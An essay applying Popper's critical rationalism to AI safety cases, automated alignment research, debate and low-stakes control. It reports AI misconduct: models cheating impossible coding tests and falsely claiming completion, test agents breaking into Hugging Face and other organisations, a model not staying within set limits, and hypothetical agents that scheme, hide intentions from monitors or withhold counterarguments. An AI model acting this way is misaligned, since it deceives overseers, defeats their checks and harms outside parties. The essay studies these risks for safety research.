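Language models can produce doubts much faster than people can. In 2024 Viger and colleagues had one generate 171 defeaters for two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Two safety experts then scored how well each defeater stated what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay and why it mattered. They gave each of these a 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if generic and 2 if specific and reasonable.

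One doubt about the accelerator was that it relied entirely on one system to detect dangerous beam losses. This doubt scored 2 for "what" and "where" but only 1 for "why", because it assumed in general terms that the detector might fail. A vaguer doubt, that the cruise control's "black box" sensing was uncertain, scored 1 for "what" and 0 for "where".

The experts often disagreed. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree (p) with how often they would agree by chance (c), given how often each of them uses each score:

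kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. On why the cruise control's flaws mattered, the experts agreed about 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. But both gave mostly 2s, so chance alone would have produced agreement on 57%, and kappa was −0.02. The highest of the six values, for where the cruise control's flaws lay, was only 0.44. (The paper's two sets, of 75 and 97 defeaters, add up to 172, one more than its stated total.)

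Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the scoring, using the defeaters on which the experts had agreed. They report that it matched individual experts more consistently, with an average accuracy score of 0.84 out of 1. But the cases on which two experts agree are probably the easier ones, and even a perfectly consistent program can be wrong. More importantly, the machine's safety depends on whether the doubts are true, and the experts and the program scored only how well someone had expressed them. Neither determined whether the accelerator's detector could actually fail.

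A false doubt does little harm if an engineer can dismiss it in a minute, and one doubt that exposes an unprotected detector could justify checking the other 170. But people have to check them all, and a developer could get an excellent score by listing many weak doubts and answering every one. AI-generated defeaters are most useful as suggestions for someone who knows the system well enough to tell which ones matter.

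### Is the format worth keeping?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer who needs only one compelling case will stop testing as soon as it has one. The Nimrod example gives some support to both objections. Leveson complained in 2011 that hardly anyone had tested whether writing safety cases makes systems safer, so their long use in other industries isn't strong evidence that they work.

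Feakins and colleagues report the objections by Greenblatt and by Bowen, and reply that these describe safety cases done badly. Engineers speak of "paper safety" when a case merely approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues argue that in a well-run industry, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and revise it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made over years, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the argument. AI developers have mostly written their cases after training a model, to explain why they found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues think that developers who use the term "safety case" without following the method can't appeal to the record of nuclear power and aviation.

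This is a fair criticism of AI developers, but it doesn't fully answer Greenblatt. If the benefit comes from identifying hazards early and designing against them, a company could do that without presenting the results as an argument for its own product. Haddon-Cave himself suggested replacing "safety case" with "risk case", so that authors would think about what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Some AI researchers have since proposed writing a risk case alongside each safety case, which would at least give somebody the job of arguing that the system is unsafe.

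The best argument for the format is that it lets critics find the premises a conclusion depends on. Because DeepMind's researchers put their premise about human oversight in its own box, six outsiders with little access to the company could see that the conclusion depended on it and look for exceptions. A list of test results alone would have let them question the tests, but it would have hidden that premise. This advantage is lost when the author leaves out the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues found a published example that attached test results to the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues found the same gap in DeepMind's case.

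A newer objection is that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that writing a good one used to require understanding, but people without it can now use AI tools to produce a coherent document. AI-written assessments can also contain errors that nobody notices. The researchers propose that whoever approves a release should have to explain the argument, predict how the system will behave, challenge the case and revise it when something changes. They have devised tests of these abilities but haven't yet given them to anyone.

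## When is surviving criticism enough to go ahead?

People who approve bridges or AI systems can't wait for criticism to run out, because there could always be a flaw nobody has thought of yet. Critical rationalism sets no point at which an idea becomes safe to act on, and Salmon complained that it gives no reason to act on well-tested ideas at all. People therefore still need a way to judge how much criticism is enough for each decision.

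One of Popper's arguments for criticism was that it helps people survive their mistakes. An animal that wrongly takes a river to be safe may drown, but people can state the same belief, look for errors in it and drop it before anyone enters the water. Popper wrote that scientists try to let their false theories "die in their stead", while the believer "perishes with his false beliefs".

Criticism can correct a theory that people have already acted on only if its errors become visible and somebody survives them. In the first clinic in Vienna, 1,989 women died between 1841 and 1846, and chlorine washing would probably have saved most of them. Doctors did not reject the theories about atmosphere and overcrowding in time to prevent these deaths. The hospital survived and its doctors could learn, so medicine could still correct the error, although the correction could not help the women who had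 died.

### Small reforms

Popper gave similar advice about politics in a 1940 lecture, reprinted in leontrolski's blog post *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022). He attacked "Utopian" politicians, who draw up a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuild everything to match. He preferred *piecemeal* reform, which changes one institution at a time to reduce some obvious evil such as unemployment. If a new insurance scheme turns out badly, it does limited damage and a government can adjust it without much trouble.

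Popper also thought that large reforms make mistakes harder to find. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when a government changes many institutions at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect. Rebuilding a society also inconveniences so many people that its leaders have to ignore most complaints, and he expected them to ignore reasonable ones too. After enough sacrifices, powerful people will have a stake in calling the plan a success.

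Popper pointed out that a small experiment, such as a new tax, can take place in the middle of a real society. This answers a Utopian who might call small experiments unrealistic, though Popper agreed that socialism in one isolated village shows little about socialism in a country. He also answered the objection that engineers plan whole factories from blueprints. He replied that they can do so only because they have already made their mistakes on models and older factories, so large-scale planning works only within the range of that experience.

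Some reforms can't be piecemeal, though. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, it could not test the change on a tenth of its drivers first. It can also be hard to tell beforehand whether a reform is small enough to undo. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Popper, when he wrote his main political works, still counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. It puts the deaths from the Soviet collectivisation of farming at some 10 million.

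People can recover from an enormous error. Popper imagined a disaster that destroys all machines and everyone's memory of how to use them, but spares the libraries and people's ability to learn from books. After much suffering, he thought, civilisation would get going again. If the libraries were destroyed too, he thought it would not return for many millennia. He meant this to show that knowledge exists outside people's heads, but it also suggests that the errors to fear most are those that destroy the means of correcting them.

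### Can alignment research learn from its failures?

Some researchers fear that a mistake about a very capable AI system would be that sort of error. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply this worry to a popular plan for making such systems safe. Under the plan, AI agents do more and more of the alignment research, and each generation helps people judge whether the next is safe by estimating the probability that it is not scheming.

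Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either. They also set aside cases where the research has obviously failed. They worry that people and agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong, and release a dangerous system because they believed it.

The plan resembles piecemeal reform, because each agent should be only slightly more capable than the last. But a wrongly approved agent helps assess its successor, so an early mistake can spread. If each of 20 assessments independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 67%. An early mistake would matter much less if people could catch it later and go back, as they usually can in science.

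Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated trial and error has corrected bad judgement in many fields. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment counted against it, and Einstein's 1905 theory let physicists do without it. That correction took 18 years, but nobody's safety depended on it. Correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could fail altogether in AI alignment, because people might discover the mistake only when a system does something catastrophic.

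Their main premise is the familiar one that nobody can safely test a powerful system by giving it a real chance to cause a disaster. So developers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of activity inside the network. Somebody then has to judge how much these results reveal about how the system would behave when the stakes are real. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, meaning that it has no clear standard of success and people make systematic errors in it.

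The premise seems right about catastrophes but too strong about alignment failures in general. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that researchers can test their methods on today's weaker models, which are often easy to catch because they write down what they intend to do. Failures in these models provide safe feedback, but they can't show whether the same methods would work on a system that hides its intentions too well for people to detect. This limit matters more if systems suddenly become good at hiding their intentions, because developers may then see very few clumsy attempts at concealment. If the ability grows slowly, developers should see many such attempts first and have time to learn from them.

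### Ten papers with one assumption

Suppose ten studies suggest that a new agent is safe, but all of them rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten studies may be worthless.

Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Start with an even chance that the agent is scheming. Suppose an honest agent passes every test, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so after ten passes the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now add a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes everything. Its chance of passing all ten becomes:

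0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

The probability of scheming after ten passes is now about 9%, roughly ninety times as high as before. A hundred more tests of the same kind would leave it at about 9%. But one good test that doesn't depend on the theory could reduce it a great deal, and so could a serious attempt to refute the theory.

This step in the argument is sound, and it would apply equally to research done entirely by people. The practical difficulty is finding out what the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. If someone tosses two coins and notes whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. A new ability can also create a connection between studies. If an agent learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't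 will fail at once.

Reviewers could avoid some of this by relying on a few decisive studies, but then their conclusion would depend on who chose the studies. Critical rationalists would rather look for faults in the claim that the agent is safe than add up favourable results, but they too could overlook a hidden assumption.

### The errors that get past reviewers

Any review leaves behind the errors that reviewers are worst at finding. Suppose a report contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. That leaves 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. This happens with human authors too.

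Training agents against their reviewers may make surviving criticism weaker evidence of quality. If developers reward agents for work that reviewers approve, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, but nothing discourages their other mistakes. Reviewers will then raise fewer objections, and they can't tell from this whether the research has become more accurate or only more convincing.

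Agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that someone is testing it. They expect agents to produce more papers than people can read carefully, and eventually arguments that people can't follow.

The evidence Bowkis and colleagues cite supports their argument only indirectly. When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 coding tasks that were impossible to complete, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of cases. These are serious faults, but the developers caught them because they knew the tasks were impossible. These rates don't measure how many errors go unnoticed when nobody knows the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues also don't measure whether agents' errors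 are harder to find than those of human researchers.

Researchers could measure how much a review misses, as the trial with planted errors did for the *British Medical Journal*. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could also give agents a question that people have already answered, but too recently for the published answer to be in the agents' training data. Experiments like these are easier to run on agents than on people, since the same agent can repeat a task a thousand times without remembering it.

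Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time. A fallibilist will doubt that anyone can guarantee this. The paper's argument supports other responses at least as well, such as not letting the agents make the final decision, or arranging things so that people can survive a wrong assessment.

### Avoiding errors or correcting them

In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, the alignment researcher Worley (2019) argued that researchers should be willing to reject more methods that would have worked in order to accept fewer that would fail. Wrongly rejecting a method delays the benefits of AI, while wrongly accepting one could destroy humanity.

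A little arithmetic shows how far this goes. Let B be the benefit if a project works and L the loss if it fails, and count doing nothing as zero. Going ahead is worthwhile only if the chance of failure, p, satisfies:

p < B / (B + L)

If the loss is as large as the benefit, the limit is 50%. If the loss is 99 times as large, the limit is 1%, and at 9,999 times it is 0.01%. The 9% left over in the ten-test example would be acceptable for many ordinary projects but far too high for a system that might cause a catastrophe.

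Worley also recommended choosing assumptions that do the least harm if they are false. For example, he thought it safer to build an AI system that leaves open whether there are moral facts than one that assumes it can discover them. If there are no moral facts, the second system might mistake an arbitrary rule for one and override what people want.

His argument assumes that doing nothing does little harm, which isn't always true. If a careful developer rejects a method and a careless rival then releases something worse, the rejection has protected nobody. The rule also needs a limit, because fallibilism implies that any method might fail, and someone who accepted no risk could never approve anything.

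Deutsch takes this point much further in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that problems are inevitable and that nobody can foresee most of them, because nobody can know today what people will discover later. Avoiding everything that might be dangerous therefore can't keep people safe, and it slows the growth of the knowledge and wealth they will need when an unexpected danger arrives. In his view, many past civilisations perished because they didn't know enough to solve their problems, and more caution about new ideas would not have saved them.

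Deutsch is right that inaction has victims too. If Semmelweis had waited until he could answer every objection, he would have waited about thirty years, for Pasteur. He was right to start washing in 1847 with major objections still unanswered, because washing was cheap and the hospital could have stopped it at any time. Most of those objections were to his theory of corpse matter, and a physician who rejected that theory entirely still had no good reason to refuse to wash his hands.

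But Deutsch's argument is weaker for errors that nobody survives. He defends progress because people can correct their mistakes, so by his own reasoning they should be especially careful with anything that could end their ability to do so. He could agree with Bowkis and colleagues on that and still disagree about whether advanced AI poses that danger, and no general theory of knowledge can settle that question.

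Many AI developers prefer a middle course, releasing systems gradually so that users find faults the testers missed while the systems are still too weak to do great harm. This applies Popper's piecemeal method to technology, and it has advantages. METR's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came partly from the model's weeks in public use. The method doesn't work well for failures that stay hidden until a system has more power, or for releases that nobody can take back, such as a model whose weights anyone can download.

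### Correction after failure in 2026

Both sides could cite events from the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that it halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI also began rewriting its safety rules, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September, after further incidents, the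 company announced a wider pause, which the Associated Press covered in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

This was the kind of error correction that Deutsch and the supporters of gradual release expect. People found the failures and survived them, and the companies changed what they were doing. But the details were less reassuring. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The July break-ins happened during testing, so a cautious public release would not have prevented them. The first round of pauses also didn't prevent the incidents that led to the next round.

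One correction came before a failure instead of after it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, published by Reuters in September, says that OpenAI dropped a release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it in internal tests. Criticism seems to have changed a decision here, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic had little chance to do so.

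None of this refutes Bowkis and colleagues, because these agents did things that outsiders or monitoring software could notice, and the argument is about systems that give no such signs. But it shows that companies will sometimes stop when they see a failure, which makes finding ways to see failures early more valuable.

### Can AI systems supply the missing criticism?

If people can't find the flaws in an AI system's work, another AI system might. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a training method called *debate*, in which two systems argue about the answer to a question, a person decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on the method.

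The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose one system, Alice, reports the result of a calculation with a million steps, and her opponent, Bob, disputes it. Alice has to state the result at the halfway point, and Bob says whether the error comes before or after it. They then split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, one step is left, which a person can check. In theory, if both debaters had unlimited computing power, played perfectly and could cross-examine each other, a judge with modest resources could settle questions whose proofs are exponentially longer than anything the judge could read.

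Debate also rewards a critic for finding faults. This should help, since the journal reviewers who disliked a paper's results were the most likely to spot its mistake.

Real debaters, however, have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can work out which. Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, but if he has to name the false claim, he has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. Long false arguments will win if the judge sides with Alice when Bob can't name it, but long true arguments will lose if the judge sides with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere. Researchers call Alice's tactic an *obfuscated argument*.

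Buhl and colleagues base their case on a newer form of debate. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives each one a probability. This lets Bob express doubt about the argument even if he can't find the flaw. If he gives each of 1,000 independent claims a probability of 99.9%, the chance that they are all true is only 37%. The rewards are supposed to make obfuscation a losing strategy for Alice.

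In the same example, if Bob gives each claim 99.99% instead, the chance that all are true rises to 90%. This reverses the verdict, even though the change in each estimate is too small for anyone to judge. Buhl and colleagues therefore have to assume that the verdict doesn't depend on such small differences. Where it does, their method gives no answer. That is safe, but the method won't be much use if it happens often.

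When Buhl and colleagues wrote, experiments with debate had given mixed results. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when the debaters had little or no extra information. A system acting as a critic might also avoid certain good counterarguments during training to keep people from learning of them, and training can't reward an argument that the system never makes. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out, though they list several ideas.

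Two debaters built from the same model may also share a blind spot, which was the problem with the ten papers, and no reward will make them point out a mistake that neither can see. Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the debate proposal a year earlier, add that existing forms of debate weren't designed to combine uncertain and overlapping evidence, which a safety assessment has to do. AI critics are therefore probably most useful when they were trained differently from the author and when people can check what they find, as they can with the doubts that language models generate for safety cases.

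AI agents can already do useful alignment research when people set a clear target. One such target is *performance gap recovered*, which measures how well a strong model learns from a weaker teacher. Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly. The strong model would reach 80% if it learned from correct answers, and it reaches 75% when it learns from the teacher. It has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, a score of 0.75. An agent can try many ways to raise the score, and people can check the result because they know the correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the stage at which agents also invent the scores. A subtle fault in a score would then affect all the research that tries to raise it, and people reading the results might never learn why the numbers looked so good.

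### Making mistakes affordable

Buhl and colleagues aim to use debate to limit the share of bad answers, not to remove every error, and to use the system only where a few bad answers are tolerable. They call such a setting *low-stakes*, an idea they take from Christiano. A setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at risk, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it. For example, an assistant that can lose at most $50 on each decision, and makes 200 decisions before it can be retrained, can lose at most $10,000 in that time.

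With a perfect training signal, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned system then grows no faster than ρk√T, up to a constant, where T is the number of decisions. So the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system keeps learning. This closely resembles Popper's account of piecemeal reform, with ρ standing for the damage a reform can do and k for how long it takes to adjust.

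In their example, a research agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the whole centre. The agent can't do much harm from inside, but a single paper could do a lot of harm if it persuaded people to release an unsafe successor. Whether a setting is low-stakes therefore depends on what people do with the system's answers as well as on how securely they isolate the system.

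This suggests using the formula for acceptable risk as a guide to reducing the possible loss, L. Nobody knows the probability, p, for a new kind of AI system, and critical rationalists would distrust any estimate of it. Developers often have more control over L, because they can limit what a system can reach, keep the ability to shut it down and put off any step they can't reverse. Reducing L also makes it less important to settle the argument about p.

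How hard people should look for objections then depends on whether an error would show itself and whether anyone could undo it:

| Would the error show? | Could people undo it? | Example | What to do before going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | Yes | A new hand-washing rule | Look for obvious objections, then try it |
| Soon | No | A bridge that might collapse under traffic | Test models and parts, and try it with nobody at risk |
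| Late or never | Yes | A badly worded staff survey | Arrange outside checks, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers find them |
| Late or never | No | Giving control of AI research to a system that may hide its aims | Have independent critics attack the shared assumptions, and don't go ahead on the strength of good test results alone |

### When an objection is still open

Some objections will remain unanswered even after a long search, and they don't all deserve the same response. "Something might go wrong that nobody has imagined" applies to every option, including doing nothing, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. It is still a good reason to keep a way of stopping. An objection that describes how the failure would happen deserves much more attention. If somebody can test it with little effort, they should do so before anyone goes ahead.

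If no test is possible in advance, the next step is to try a smaller or more reversible version of the plan. If there is no such version, and the objection describes a plausible way the plan could lead to an irreparable loss, the plan should wait, even if the objection is probably wrong and the plan has survived every other criticism. The decision to wait should also be criticized. Some people may argue that a rival will go ahead anyway, or that people will die because of the delay. Others can check these claims, which are sometimes true.

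The decision to go ahead shouldn't rest only with people who gain from it. Popper thought the main question about government was how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, and the same question applies to approvals. A company that has spent billions on a model has the same stake in its success that Popper feared planners had in their grand plans. Somebody without that stake should be able to stop the release. The people who accept a remaining risk should write down what would show that they were wrong and what they would do then.

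Suppose the bridge engineer and her colleague still disagree about the spring flood after doing every calculation they can think of. She can open the bridge for the summer, put sensors on the piers, and close the road in spring before the water reaches the height at which he expects them to fail. If he is right, she will lose an expensive bridge, but nobody will be on it. A developer whose system may recognise when people are watching can't trust monitoring as much as she can trust her sensors, and so has less justification for deploying the system while an objection stands.
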